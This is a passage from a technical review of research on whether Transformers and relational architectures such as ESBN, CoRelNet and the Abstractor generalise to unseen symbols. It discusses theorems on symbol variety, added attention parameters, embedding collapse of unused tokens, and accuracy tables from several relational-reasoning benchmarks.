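The table below adds the share of pairs of αβ strings that have a symbol in common, using a formula from *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (Guan and Bradic, 2026). The share matters because the argument from N works only when most pairs have none in common.

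| Symbols in training | ρ | √(1/ρ) | Pairs of αβ strings that share a symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 70% |
| 15 | 7.5 | 0.37 | 26% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.14 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.04% |

Cutting the ρ part of the limit to a tenth takes a hundred times as many symbols, and they must be about equally common. If a training set had 10,000 symbols but one of them appeared in half of the αβ strings, ρ could be no higher than 2, which is worse than using five symbols equally often.

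Tasks that use more symbols at once need larger alphabets. Each distribution-of-three problem contains four characters, so with an alphabet of five characters, ρ is only 1.25 and √(1/ρ) is 0.89. This is consistent with Webb and colleagues' finding that their Transformer, when trained on five characters, solved same/different but not distribution-of-three.

The comparison is only suggestive, though, because C differs between tasks and nobody has worked out its value. The theorem also sets only an upper limit on the error. It implies that a Transformer will succeed if the data are varied enough, but it doesn't rule out success with less varied data. For example, the Transformer got a perfect score on same/different with five characters, where the theorem guarantees little.

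Guan and Bradic found that ρ is also too coarse. Two training sets can have the same ρ and the same number of overlaps between strings, yet lead to different accuracy, because in one of them a few strings overlap with many others. Overlaps can even be harmless. In an idealised example for telling αβα from αββ, half of the pairs with one string from each template distort the scores, but the distortions cancel exactly. Guan and Bradic also extended the theory from predicting a number to choosing between fixed labels, which is how most experiments train their networks. They too kept every layer but the last at its random starting values.

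### Copying a symbol never seen in training

The tasks so far have numbers as answers. A language model often has to answer with a symbol, which is harder. In the simplest case, the template is α and the answer is also α. A model trains on A → A, B → B and C → C, and is then tested on D → D.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues studied a network that has only an attention layer and, like many language models, uses the same vectors for input and output symbols. They proved that as these vectors get longer, the rate at which the error on D falls at the start of training goes to zero.

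The reason lies in two matrices, W_V and W_O. An attention layer usually has several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. In each head, W_V produces the values and W_O turns their mixture back into a vector with as many entries as the embeddings. To copy a symbol, the product W_V W_Oᵀ must pass its embedding through unchanged. Training makes it do so for A, B and C. As with the query and key matrices, this helps D only if D's embedding overlaps with theirs. Random vectors tend to overlap less the more entries they have, and the typical overlap between two of length 1 falls from about 0.09 with 128 entries to 0.03 with 1,024.

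This is the old copying failure, but with directions in place of input units. It also gets worse as the model gets larger, which the experiments confirmed. Transformers with longer embeddings did worse at copying unseen symbols. The proof covers only the very start of training, so it does not rule out later improvement.

### Two added parameters

The proofs suggested two small changes to each attention head. Both use the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector as it is.

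- **For comparing:** replace W_K W_Qᵀ with W_K W_Qᵀ + aI, where a is one trainable number. This adds a times the plain dot product of two items to their attention score, so the head can detect a match between two copies of a symbol it has never met.
- **For copying:** replace W_V W_Oᵀ with W_V W_Oᵀ + bI, where b is another trainable number. This adds b times the embeddings that the head attends to directly to its output. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, with this change, the error on an unseen symbol does fall at the start of training, however long the embeddings are.

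On template tasks, the changes cut the training data needed about tenfold. A typical experiment used a two-layer Transformer with 16 heads per layer and tested it on 100 examples from a separate alphabet. The number of symbols in training always equalled the number of examples, so the experiments do not separate the effect of more examples from that of more varied ones.

The changes also helped with ordinary text. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, from scratch on two collections of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for the next token, so lower is better. Perplexity fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on Wikitext2 and from 16.83 to 16.40 on Wikitext103, which is about fifty times larger. The changes added 288 parameters to the 117 million in the version of GPT-2 they used.

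Guan and Bradic tested the two changes separately in one-layer Transformers, with a and b each fixed at either 0 or 100. The change for comparing mattered most for telling αβα from αββ. The change for copying mattered most for outputting a string's most frequent symbol, especially with little training data. Using both worked best overall. The unmodified Transformer could also generalise to unseen symbols, but it needed many more examples.

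These changes give an ordinary Transformer a built-in operation for comparing items directly, which ESBN has from the start. Training cannot tie this operation to particular symbols. The unmodified Transformer eventually solves comparison tasks without it, so on those tasks the benefit is that the model needs less training data.

### Several unseen symbols at once

There is another obstacle to copying. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained ten-layer Transformers on logic puzzles such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?" The models had to write out each step of reasoning, naming the symbols, before answering. The training alphabet had 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 symbols, and the researchers kept 100 more out of training.

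All the models solved puzzles with familiar symbols. The standard Transformer failed if a puzzle contained even one unseen symbol, because it had learned never to produce that symbol. Lazić and colleagues added a set of attention heads that copy embeddings straight to the output, a variant of the bI change. With a large enough alphabet, the modified model solved puzzles in which only the symbol in the final question was new, but it failed when every symbol was new, even with 9,600 symbols in training.

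The cause is that the model can no longer tell the unseen symbols apart. The model uses the same vector to read a symbol and to produce it. Symbols that never occur in training are never the right answer, so training pushes all their vectors away from the model's internal states in much the same way. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, also shrinks the differences between these vectors. Lazić and colleagues proved that, under ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, the vectors draw closer together once the model fits its training data well. They observed the same collapse with AdamW, the optimiser they and many others use in practice.

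Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google, shows signs of the same effect. Its vocabulary includes 99 tokens that Google deliberately left unused. In the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity between these tokens' vectors is 0.78, where 1 means they point in the same direction. For randomly chosen tokens in normal use, it is 0.09. The effect is weaker in the largest model, where the figures are 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues trained the smallest model further on logic puzzles, the model reached about 90 per cent accuracy in under 500 steps with letters or adjectives as symbols, but needed about 5,000 steps with the unused tokens.

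Freezing the symbol vectors at their random starting values allowed all the models, including those without copying heads, to generalise to unseen symbols. This needs no change to the architecture, though copying heads improved accuracy further or reduced the variety of symbols needed. Resetting the vectors every 100 steps also worked, given enough symbols or copying heads. But a general language model benefits from learning its word vectors, so neither remedy is ideal.

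These results narrow the claim that varied data is enough. With 9,600 symbols, standard training still did not produce a Transformer that could reason with new symbols, but a different training method did, without built-in binding.

### How far the theorems reach

The attention matrices in the main theorem never change, so the theorem does not show that a Transformer learns to compare or bind symbols. The attention operation itself does the comparing, and training only changes how the last layer uses the result. The MLP result supports this reading, since no amount of varied data helps a network that has one input unit per symbol in each position. The theorem is therefore evidence that varied data is enough for a network that already compares its inputs, without a separate memory for symbols.

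Real Transformers train all their weights, and this seems to help. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that a network generalised when they trained only its last layer, as the theorem predicts, but it needed more examples and more passes through them than when they trained the whole network. Tong and Pehlevan found a similar difference in their 2025 study of MLPs. When the hidden units changed a lot during training, a few symbols were enough, and accuracy did not depend on the length of the symbol vectors. When the hidden units hardly changed, the number of symbols needed could grow with the square of that length. A theory with frozen features may thus overestimate how much variety a Transformer needs. The infinite width and the cosine activation function probably matter less. Boix-Adserà and colleagues chose the cosine for convenience and expect most other functions to work, though they have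 not proved it.

The way they chose which test error to report makes the Transformer look better than it would in ordinary use. They trained each network for 1,000 passes through the data, then reported the test error from the pass that did best on a separate set of unseen symbols. This shows that the network generalised at some point in training, but not that it continued to. In experiments by Lazić and colleagues, models with copying heads and 600 or 2,400 symbols handled a single unseen symbol early in training but later lost the ability. Only the model with 9,600 symbols kept it.

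Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, proved a related result for a Transformer whose attention does learn. In their task, a special trigger symbol appears twice in a sequence, and the model must repeat whatever followed it the first time. The training sequences have as many filler symbols before the first trigger as between the answer and the second trigger. With 10 fillers in each gap, the second trigger is at position 23 and the answer is at position 12. The model can learn the general rule, which is to look for the earlier trigger, or it can learn that the answer is always halfway along. Both methods give perfect results in training, but only the general rule works when the gaps differ in length.

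Which method the model learns depends on how varied the gaps are. Kawata and colleagues weight each gap length by its probability divided by the length, and calculate the largest weight as a share of the total. This share is 1 if all the gaps have the same length, and about 0.14 if they range evenly from 10 to 19. The model learns the rule when the share is low and the shortcut when it is high, and the threshold falls as the number of different trigger symbols rises. The proof covers only one large training step for each of two weight matrices, and the model's input includes the identity of the preceding symbol. The test changes only the positions, not the symbols. Even so, the result shows that variety in the training data can determine what the attention mechanism itself learns.

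Neither result is much evidence about how Transformers handle problems that grow. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, trained Transformers on small problems, then allowed them a little extra training as the problems got larger. That was enough for sorting, matching short strings and a copying task like that of Kawata and colleagues, but not for finding the shortest path through a network or parsing a formal grammar.

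GPT-2 provides the evidence that ordinary data can teach a fully trained Transformer of realistic size what the repairs build in. Boix-Adserà and colleagues took a copy pretrained on a large body of text and trained it further to tell αβα from αββ. It did better on unseen symbols than a copy that started from random weights. In some of its attention heads, the matrix W_K W_Qᵀ had much larger numbers along its diagonal than elsewhere, roughly what adding aI would produce. Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggest that these heads may explain the advantage. If so, GPT-2 had learned from text a general way to compare symbols, which it could then apply to symbols it had not met in that task.

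## The case that built-in binding saves data but is not required

GPT-2 needed a large body of text to learn its way of comparing symbols. This need for data is central to the third position, which holds that built-in binding only saves data. In *Abstractors and Relational Cross-Attention*, Altabaa, Webb and two colleagues (2023) argue for this position and propose a modified Transformer, the Abstractor. Two of the four, Taylor Webb and Jonathan Cohen, had also built ESBN and had earlier called binding a necessary component of human-like abstraction. In the 2023 paper they make the weaker claim that the Transformer is "versatile enough to learn such relational tasks given enough data".

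If built-in binding saves data but is not required, the gap between transformers and symbol-binding networks should close as the training data grow, and built-in binding should help little on tasks that depend mainly on what the items are, such as predicting the next word of a text.

### Why a restriction can save data

In their review, Webb and colleagues use the term relational bottleneck for any design that passes only the relations between items from perception to later processing. ESBN has one because its controller never receives the images, while self-attention lacks one because its values carry the items' content.

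Suppose a model has to learn to tell ABA from ABB using five characters. There are 20 sequences of each type. A model that receives the characters could memorise all 40, or learn many rules that depend on particular characters. A model that receives only the similarity matrix has two cases to tell apart. It has far fewer wrong solutions to rule out, so it needs fewer examples.

This only works on purely relational tasks. The review uses information theory to define these as tasks where, once we know the relations between the items, knowing the items themselves does not help us predict the answer. Sorting objects by rank is such a task, since the order of every pair determines the answer.

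In a partly relational task, a model needs content as well as relations. To expand (2x + 3)(x − 1), it has to work out which terms multiply which, but it also needs the numbers themselves, which a strict bottleneck would discard. For tasks like this, Altabaa and colleagues give the decoder both the Abstractor's output and that of an ordinary Transformer encoder. Human reasoning also mixes relations with content, and the review suggests that a bottleneck that lets some content through may be a better model of it than a strict one.

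### Relational cross-attention

The Abstractor computes a score for every pair of items from a query and a key, as self-attention does. Altabaa and colleagues treat this score as the relation itself:

r(x, y) = φq(x) · φk(y)

The learned functions φq and φk pick out the features to compare. With several heads, the model can compute several relations at once, such as one for colour and one for shape. Self-attention would now use the scores to mix the items' values. The Abstractor uses them to mix symbols:

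A = σ(φq(X)φk(X)ᵀ)S

Here S is a table with one symbol vector for each item, and σ is either softmax or a simpler function. Altabaa and colleagues call this operation relational cross-attention. The table below shows its output at the third position of a sequence in the earlier simplified case, where each item serves as its own query and key.

| Sequence | Self-attention | Relational cross-attention, with softmax | Relational cross-attention, without softmax |
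|---|---|---|---|
| A B A | 0.84 A + 0.16 B | 0.42 s1 + 0.16 s2 + 0.42 s3 | s1 + s3 |
| C D C | 0.84 C + 0.16 D | 0.42 s1 + 0.16 s2 + 0.42 s3 | s1 + s3 |
| A B B | 0.16 A + 0.84 B | 0.16 s1 + 0.42 s2 + 0.42 s3 | s2 + s3 |

The symbols serve the same purpose as the fixed vectors P1, P2 and P3 in the earlier example, so whatever a later layer learns about A B A also applies to C D C.

The choice of σ matters because softmax can hide how strong a match is, which is why ESBN needed confidence values. The Abstractor can avoid this by applying a function to each score separately or by using the raw scores.

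Replacing the values keeps the items' content out of later processing, but φq and φk still depend on the training items. If both are the same matrix W, an item's score with itself is the squared length of Wx, which is positive for practically any item, including new ones. If the matrices differ, a new item may not match itself, as in a standard Transformer. A relation like "larger than" needs different matrices, because the score for x and y must differ from the score for y and x. The Abstractor can therefore represent more kinds of relation than ESBN, but it doesn't guarantee that matching carries over to new items.

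The symbols can come from three places:

- **Position:** the first item in a sequence always gets the first symbol, the second gets the second, and so on.
- **Relative position:** the symbol depends on how far one item is from another, such as "two places back".
- **Symbolic attention:** the model learns a library of symbols, each with its own binding vector. It compares an item with the binding vectors and retrieves a mixture of the symbols that match best.

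In symbolic attention, an item's features determine its symbol, so the symbol carries some information about the item's content. In a mathematics problem, for example, the digits might share one symbol and the operators another. Altabaa and colleagues compare this to a word's grammatical role.

### Order and the card game SET

Altabaa and colleagues first tested whether the Abstractor could learn an order. They created 64 random vectors, ranked them, and trained models to judge which of two came first. Of the 4,096 possible pairs, they used up to half for training and 35 per cent for the final test. The test pairs were new combinations of the same 64 vectors, so the test did not measure performance on unseen symbols. A model could infer the order of a new pair from other pairs, since if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c.

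The Abstractor learned the order, but an MLP did not. Neither did CoRelNet, a 2022 network that passes only a similarity matrix to an MLP. CoRelNet succeeded once Altabaa and colleagues gave it different matrices for the two items in a pair. So a relational bottleneck helps only if it can express the relation the task needs.

The next task used the card game SET. Each card has a colour, number, shape and fill, with three possible values for each. Three cards form a "set" if, for every attribute, they are either all the same or all different. The models had to classify three pictured cards as a set or not. The Abstractor did much better than an MLP and two other relational networks, CoRelNet and PrediNet. The standard CoRelNet stayed at chance, 50 per cent, however much data it had.

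Altabaa and colleagues also compared the Abstractor with an MLP that received the relations as input, encoded in 12 bits. The Abstractor needed only slightly more data than the MLP, but they had already trained its heads to judge whether two cards matched on each attribute.

Neither experiment included a Transformer, but a test on a harder version of the game did. In *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2023) tested whether models could tell if any three of five cards formed a set. Their own network, which compares patterns of relations across groups of cards, scored 97.9 per cent on sets that were not in its training data. They tuned the settings of the rival models, including a Transformer, in 1,600 runs, but the best of these, a graph neural network, reached only 67.5 per cent.

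This result is some evidence against the view that more data closes the gap, because the training sets were already varied: the training hands drew on 70 per cent of the 1,080 possible sets. But it doesn't show that the bottleneck alone is enough, because CoRelNet and PrediNet also failed. Altabaa and Lafferty conclude that a model needs both a bias towards relations and a way to build relations out of other relations.

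### Sorting, with a Transformer for comparison

The clearest comparison between the Abstractor and a Transformer comes from a sorting task. Altabaa and colleagues made 48 objects by combining each of 4 random vectors with each of 12 others. They ranked the objects by the first part, breaking ties by the second. A model received ten objects in random order and had to list their positions in sorted order. They varied the training set from 100 to 3,000 sequences and ran each model ten times at every size.

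The Abstractor needed far fewer sequences than the Transformer, although it had fewer parameters (about 387,000 against 470,000). A third model was identical to the Abstractor except that it retrieved the encoder's content instead of symbols. It learned much more slowly than the Abstractor, so the data saving came from the symbols and not from the extra module. With 3,000 sequences the Transformer could also learn the task, as expected if built-in binding saves data but is not required.

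However, the Transformer does not seem to have learned the same thing. Altabaa and colleagues first trained both models on 3,000 sequences with a different ranking, made by shuffling the order of the first parts but not the second. The Abstractor then learned the original ranking much faster, while the Transformer gained nothing from the earlier training. They attribute this to the Transformer's mixing of relations with content. In another test, they multiplied every object by the same random matrix, which changes the objects but roughly preserves the pattern of dot products between them. Neither model had trained on these altered objects, and the Abstractor performed better on them.

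The review by Webb and colleagues describes an experiment in which ESBN, an LSTM and a Transformer learned to count out a requested number of objects. The Transformer took about as long to learn each new number as the one before. ESBN learned the numbers up to four gradually and then, after five, learned the higher ones quickly, much as children do.

### Pictures with several objects

ESBN received one character per picture, but to work with a scene of several objects, a network must first separate them. Slot attention, a method from 2020, does this with a fixed number of vectors called slots. The slots compete for the parts of an image until each describes roughly one object. The method learns by reconstructing pictures and needs no labels.

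*Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction* (Webb, Mondal and Cohen, 2023) describes OCRA, a system that combines slot attention with a relational bottleneck. For each pair of slots, OCRA computes a dot product, turns it into a vector, and adds vectors for the two objects' positions, which serve as symbols. An ordinary Transformer then processes the resulting list of relations, so OCRA changes only the Transformer's input.

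OCRA was tested on versions of the four ESBN tasks that put all the characters of a problem in one picture and shifted each at random by up to five pixels. After training on five characters, it scored 85.3 per cent on match-to-sample and 92.8 per cent on identity rules. Passing the slots straight to the Transformer lowered these scores to 74.8 and 81.2 per cent. Replacing the dot product instead with a learned layer that also gave a single number lowered them to 50.7 and 48.1 per cent. The dot product therefore does more than compress the information.

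OCRA learns from little data partly because Webb and colleagues had already trained its slot attention on 180,000 pictures of other characters. Without that pretraining, OCRA scored 58.7 and 53.5.

*Slot Abstractors* (Mondal, Cohen and Webb, 2024) replaced OCRA's Transformer with Abstractor layers. The new system could handle several kinds of rule at once and problems with more than 100 objects.

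### What happens as the number of training characters shrinks

Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026), in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, removed attention from the reasoning stage. Their system, SLOT-DWN, sorts the slots by their place in the picture and turns each one into a string of 320 bits. For every pair of objects, it uses small look-up tables to compare each bit of one string with the bit at the same position in the other. All pairs share the same tables, and further tables combine the results into a score. SLOT-DWN has no symbol vectors, because an object's place in the sorted list identifies it.

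The table below compares SLOT-DWN with OCRA and a version of STSN, which passes slots straight to a Transformer without a bottleneck. All three used slot attention pretrained on other pictures. The figures are average accuracies, in per cent, on characters that did not appear in the training problems.

| Task | STSN, 15 characters | OCRA, 15 characters | SLOT-DWN, 15 characters | STSN, 5 characters | OCRA, 5 characters | SLOT-DWN, 5 characters |
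|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | 87.5 | 96.5 | 99.7 | 68.5 | 88.0 | 98.6 |
| Match-to-sample | 96.8 | 94.4 | 97.8 | 74.0 | 85.3 | 88.5 |
| Distribution-of-three | 95.8 | 96.1 | 98.2 | 60.6 | 86.4 | 84.4 |
| Identity rules | 97.2 | 96.7 | 98.2 | 78.3 | 92.8 | 91.5 |

With five training characters, STSN trailed OCRA by 11 to 26 points. With fifteen, it matched or beat OCRA on every task except same/different. With fifty, it scored about 99 per cent on the other three tasks. This is the best evidence for the middle position, since the same Transformer-based system caught up on three of the four tasks as its training became more varied. As in the ESBN experiments, though, using more characters also allowed more training problems, so the figures cannot separate the effect of more varied characters from the effect of more problems.

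Networks with built-in relations also need varied training data. When Eren and colleagues cut the training characters for the same/different task to two, OCRA scored 66.5 per cent and SLOT-DWN 85.3 per cent. When they trained both systems on distribution-of-three with four characters and no reorderings of those characters, OCRA fell to 27.4 per cent, close to the chance level of 25 per cent, and SLOT-DWN fell to 57.9 per cent.

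A bottleneck doesn't always save data, either. In another task from Eren and colleagues, a model had to find which of three panels contained a rotated shape. With 100 training problems, SLOT-DWN scored 92.6 per cent and GAMR, an attention-based network without a bottleneck, scored 79.2. Two systems that combine a bottleneck with attention did worse than GAMR. OCRA scored 56.5, and the Slot Abstractor was near chance at 34.8. With 1,000 problems, all four scored above 90.

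SLOT-DWN did less well on problems with several rules. In the relational matrices task, a model completes a 3 × 3 grid in which one, two or three rules govern the shape, size, shade and rotation of the objects. Every model trained on 5,000 problems for each number of rules. The scores below are for shapes absent from training.

| Model | One rule | Two rules | Three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMR | 79.0 | 65.7 | 66.1 |
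| SLOT-DWN | 83.8 | 75.9 | 70.4 |
| OCRA | 87.5 | 79.1 | 76.9 |
| Slot Abstractor | 92.3 | 80.0 | 78.3 |

Eren and colleagues suspect that comparing only matching bits makes it hard for SLOT-DWN to combine rules about different attributes. This restriction had helped it learn "same" from two characters. The researchers did not test STSN on these problems, so the results do not show whether a Transformer without a bottleneck would have caught up.

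### Tasks in which content matters

Some tasks that seem to depend on content are largely relational. Segert and Cohen (2023), in *Beyond Transformers for Function Learning*, trained Transformers on 320,000 short curves and had them continue new ones. One model received the curve's values, while the other received only the differences between pairs of values and predicted how far the next value would be from each earlier one. Adding the earlier values to these predicted differences gives the next value. The average squared error was 0.545 for the first model and 0.401 for the second. But making each point attend mainly to its neighbours, which has nothing to do with relations, cut the first model's error almost as much, to 0.415.

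Mathematics problems are a better test because the numbers matter as well as the relations. Altabaa and colleagues used five kinds of problem, including solving equations and expanding polynomials, with two million training examples of each. They measured how often a model predicted the next character correctly when given the correct answer up to that point. A Transformer with an added Abstractor beat both a standard Transformer and one enlarged to roughly match its parameter count. Symbolic attention, which lets some content through, worked better than symbols based on position.

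In *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2024) then built a Transformer in which some heads retrieve content and others retrieve relations. Each relational head retrieves a list of comparison scores and a symbol indicating which item the scores concern. Unlike the Abstractor, the relational head uses one set of scores to select which items to attend to and another to describe the relation.

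They first tried this design on purely relational picture puzzles, where it needed much less data than a standard Transformer. A version with only relational heads did just slightly better than one with both kinds of head. This suggests that the data saving comes mostly from giving the network direct access to relations and that keeping content out adds little. Boix-Adserà and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since adding two parameters to each attention head also saved data without removing any content.

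The new design's gain over the standard Transformer varied across the mathematics problems. With four layers, both scored about 100 per cent at differentiating functions. The new design scored 91.4 per cent at expanding polynomials, against 89.2 for the standard Transformer, and 73.1 per cent at solving linear equations, against 53.2. The last gap is hard to interpret because the standard Transformer got worse as Altabaa and Lafferty added layers. The new design's symbols also encoded relative position, which the standard Transformer did not receive directly, so relations may not explain the whole gain.

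Accuracy also rose on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it went from 86.4 to 89.7 per cent with fewer parameters, and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, from 68.8 to 70.5 per cent.

For language, Altabaa and Lafferty trained models of three sizes on the same 10 billion tokens of text and measured their perplexity.

| Approximate size | Standard Transformer | With relational heads | Reduction |
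|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 16.94 | 16.09 | 5.0% |
| 750 million parameters | 14.65 | 14.31 | 2.3% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 13.63 | 13.43 | 1.5% |

The advantage shrank as the models grew, even though the amount of text stayed the same. Increasing model size, as well as training data, can therefore make up for a missing relational mechanism.

Altabaa and Lafferty also replaced their relational heads with the Abstractor's relational cross-attention, which retrieves only symbols. The two kinds of head did about equally well on the picture puzzles. On a collection of simple children's stories, the model with Abstractor heads predicted text no better than a standard Transformer.

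## Whether the binding network wins by binding or by a ready-made test of sameness

To find out whether ESBN wins because of its symbols or because it can detect from the start when two images match, we need a network that receives ESBN's similarity scores but has no keys. *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (Kerg, Mittal and colleagues, 2022) introduces such a network, the Compositional Relational Network (CoRelNet), which Altabaa and colleagues later compared with the Abstractor.

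### A network with only similarity scores

Like ESBN, CoRelNet first turns each image into an embedding and applies TCN. It then takes the dot product of every embedding with every embedding, including itself, and applies softmax to each row of the resulting similarity matrix. It flattens the matrix row by row and passes the result to an MLP with one hidden layer. It has no memory, no keys and no recurrent hidden state passed from one image to the next.

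With the perpendicular vectors used earlier, and leaving out TCN, the sequence A B A becomes this list:

0.42, 0.16, 0.42, 0.21, 0.58, 0.21, 0.42, 0.16, 0.42

C D C gives the same nine numbers. A B B gives 0.58, 0.21, 0.21, 0.16, 0.42, 0.42, 0.16, 0.42, 0.42. The MLP only has to tell the two lists apart. Each number always goes to the same input unit, so the seventh number reflects how well the third item matches the first.

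CoRelNet also doesn't need ESBN's confidence values. Each row of its matrix includes the item's score with itself, so a poor match shows up by comparison with that score.

On Webb and colleagues' four tasks, Kerg and colleagues found that CoRelNet generalised to new characters better than both ESBN and CoRelNet-T, a version that feeds the rows of the matrix to a Transformer instead of an MLP. ESBN had already scored 95 per cent or more on these tasks, which left little room for improvement. The harder tests used relations absent from training. In one, the models matched triplets instead of pairs. They trained on the patterns AAA, ABA and BAA and were tested only on ABC and AAB. Another test extended identity rules to rows of four images. The models trained on rows with at most two different characters and were tested on rows with three, such as ABCA. CoRelNet was nearly perfect on both and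 beat ESBN and the Transformer on every test of this kind.

Every model did worse when Kerg and colleagues also removed both ABAA and ABAB from training, but removing only one of them did not hurt CoRelNet. This is probably because these are the only training patterns that begin with ABA. Without them, the second image matches the first or the third in every training row, but in a test row such as ABCA it matches neither. A ready-made test of sameness lets a rule carry over to new items, but the network still has to learn from examples how to combine the results of several tests.

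### Changing one part at a time

Kerg and colleagues next altered ESBN, CoRelNet and CoRelNet-T in three ways. First, they fed the images' embeddings, along with the similarity scores, to the part of each network that produces the answer. On average, this made generalisation to new characters worse, because the networks could memorise what the training characters looked like. The drop was smallest on the distribution-of-three task.

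The second change replaced the plain dot product z_i · z_j with (W₁z_i) · (W₂z_j), where training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂. This asymmetric score is more flexible, and it equals the plain dot product when both matrices are the identity. But training did not find that solution, and generalisation got worse. Kerg and colleagues concluded that the symmetric form has to be built in.

If W₁ rotates every vector in a plane by 90° relative to W₂, each item scores 0 with itself, and training may correct this only for the items it includes. The same problem can occur with a Transformer's query and key matrices, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues' parameter a fixes it.

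The symmetric dot product does not always score identical objects higher than different ones, although Kerg and colleagues say it does. The vector (1, 0) scores 1 with itself but 2 with the longer vector (2, 0). Dividing the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors gives the cosine similarity, which never scores two different vectors higher than it scores a vector with itself. When Carzaniga and colleagues made this change to the original ESBN, its score with 95 characters withheld rose from 95.9 to 100 per cent on match-to-sample but fell to 70 per cent on same/different. They confirmed the drop over 100 runs.

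Third, Kerg and colleagues left the encoder at its random starting values. This reduced performance only a little on the four basic tasks, as Webb and colleagues had found with ESBN. It is enough for the encoder to give different images different embeddings, because the dot product then compares them. Only the part that turns patterns of similarity into answers needs training.

### How much TCN contributes

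All of these networks used TCN, and on some tasks it does much of the work. Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation* to keep the relations between the items in a problem while discarding their absolute size. For each feature, meaning each number in the embedding, TCN subtracts the feature's mean across the images in the problem and divides by its standard deviation:

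z′ = (z − μ) / σ

In practice, a tiny constant inside σ prevents division by zero, as the formula in the ICLR Blog Track post shows.

When a problem has only two images, TCN turns every pair of identical images into two vectors of zeros and every pair of different images into two opposite vectors. Suppose a feature has the value 3 in one image and 7 in the other. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so the rescaled values are −1 and +1. Any two clearly different values also give −1 and +1, while two equal values give 0 and 0.

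In CoRelNet, this separates identical pairs from different pairs before any learning. For an identical pair, all four scores are 0, and softmax turns them into four values of 0.5. For a different pair, each image has a large positive score with itself and an equally large negative score with the other, so softmax gives values close to 1, 0, 0, 1. The MLP only has to tell these two inputs apart. In ESBN, the confidence value starts at 0.50 for any identical pair and close to 0 for a different one.

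The same arithmetic applies to match-to-sample, because Webb and colleagues applied TCN separately to the source pair and each target pair. This gave the networks a hint about how to group the images. In the other two tasks, TCN covered all nine images at once and did not reveal the answer.

The table below shows average accuracy, in per cent, with 95 characters withheld.

| Task | ESBN with TCN | ESBN without TCN | Transformer with TCN | Transformer without TCN |
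|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | 100 | 49.8 | 100 | 73.7 |
| Match-to-sample | 95.0 | 51.0 | 79.8 | 49.9 |
| Distribution-of-three | 99.7 | 62.0 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Identity rules | 99.2 | 95.2 | 67.1 | 38.6 |

On same/different, ESBN without TCN scored 50 per cent even when no characters were withheld, so it had not learned the task. The Transformer without TCN scored 95.4 per cent on new characters after training on fifteen. ESBN's perfect score with TCN is therefore not evidence for binding. Webb and colleagues add that some models might have done better without TCN with longer training or other learning rates.

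The result is the opposite on identity rules, where ESBN without TCN beat the Transformer with TCN by 28 points. TCN cannot explain this advantage, so the cause must be how ESBN compares images or what it does with the results.

### The Relational Games

The four ESBN tasks are similar to one another, so Kerg and colleagues also used the Relational Games, a set of puzzles that Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues (2019) created for *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture*. Each puzzle places objects on a 3 × 3 grid, and the model usually answers true or false. Kerg and colleagues presented the nine cells one at a time. The models trained on pentominoes, shapes made of five squares. One test used hexominoes, made of six squares, and another used striped squares. The test objects shared no shapes or colours with the training objects.

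The table gives average accuracy on the hexominoes, in per cent. Every model used TCN. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, or 25 per cent on the colour/shape game, which has four answers.

| Game | What the model must decide | CoRelNet | ESBN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Are the two objects identical? | 94.7 | 60.9 | 96.3 |
| Between | Are the outer two of three objects in a line identical? | 96.6 | 79.5 | 90.9 |
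| Occurs | Does the top object appear in the bottom row? | 96.2 | 74.3 | 95.9 |
| Xoccurs | Does it appear there exactly once? | 92.2 | 63.0 | 75.1 |
| Row matching | Do the top and bottom rows follow the same pattern, such as AAB? | 97.7 | 81.1 | 50.3 |
| Colour/shape | Do the two objects match in colour, in shape, in both or in neither? | 47.2 | 31.2 | 89.1 |
| Left-of | Is the darker object to the left of the lighter one? | 99.2 | 49.9 | 96.0 |

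The Transformer beat ESBN on six of the seven games. On the simplest game, ESBN also lost to an LSTM without a memory, which scored 96.4 per cent. Built-in binding evidently does not guarantee success, even on a task that depends only on sameness.

ESBN's problem may be more with training than with what it can learn in principle. Its score on the "same" game varied between runs with a margin of 18 points either way, so some runs probably never learned the game. Two objects on a grid of nine leave seven blank cells, and every blank cell matches every other, so ESBN has to learn to ignore most of the matches it finds. The Webb and colleagues review of relational bottlenecks offers another reason why CoRelNet does better than ESBN. CoRelNet receives all the relations at once, whereas in ESBN the error signal has to travel back through many steps and weakens on the way.

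The Transformer's success also qualifies the result about asymmetric scores. After training on pentominoes in many colours, its learned query and key matrices could detect identical hexominoes. So a Transformer can learn a usable test of sameness, though Kerg and colleagues' models did not learn one when trained on a few characters.

Row matching is the only game on which ESBN beat the Transformer, which did no better than guessing. The game requires a second-order comparison, in which the model works out the pattern in each row and then compares the two patterns. PrediNet, which Shanahan and colleagues designed for relational tasks, also performed at chance, as did four other rivals, including the LSTM. Only the three networks whose later stages receive nothing but similarity information learned the game.

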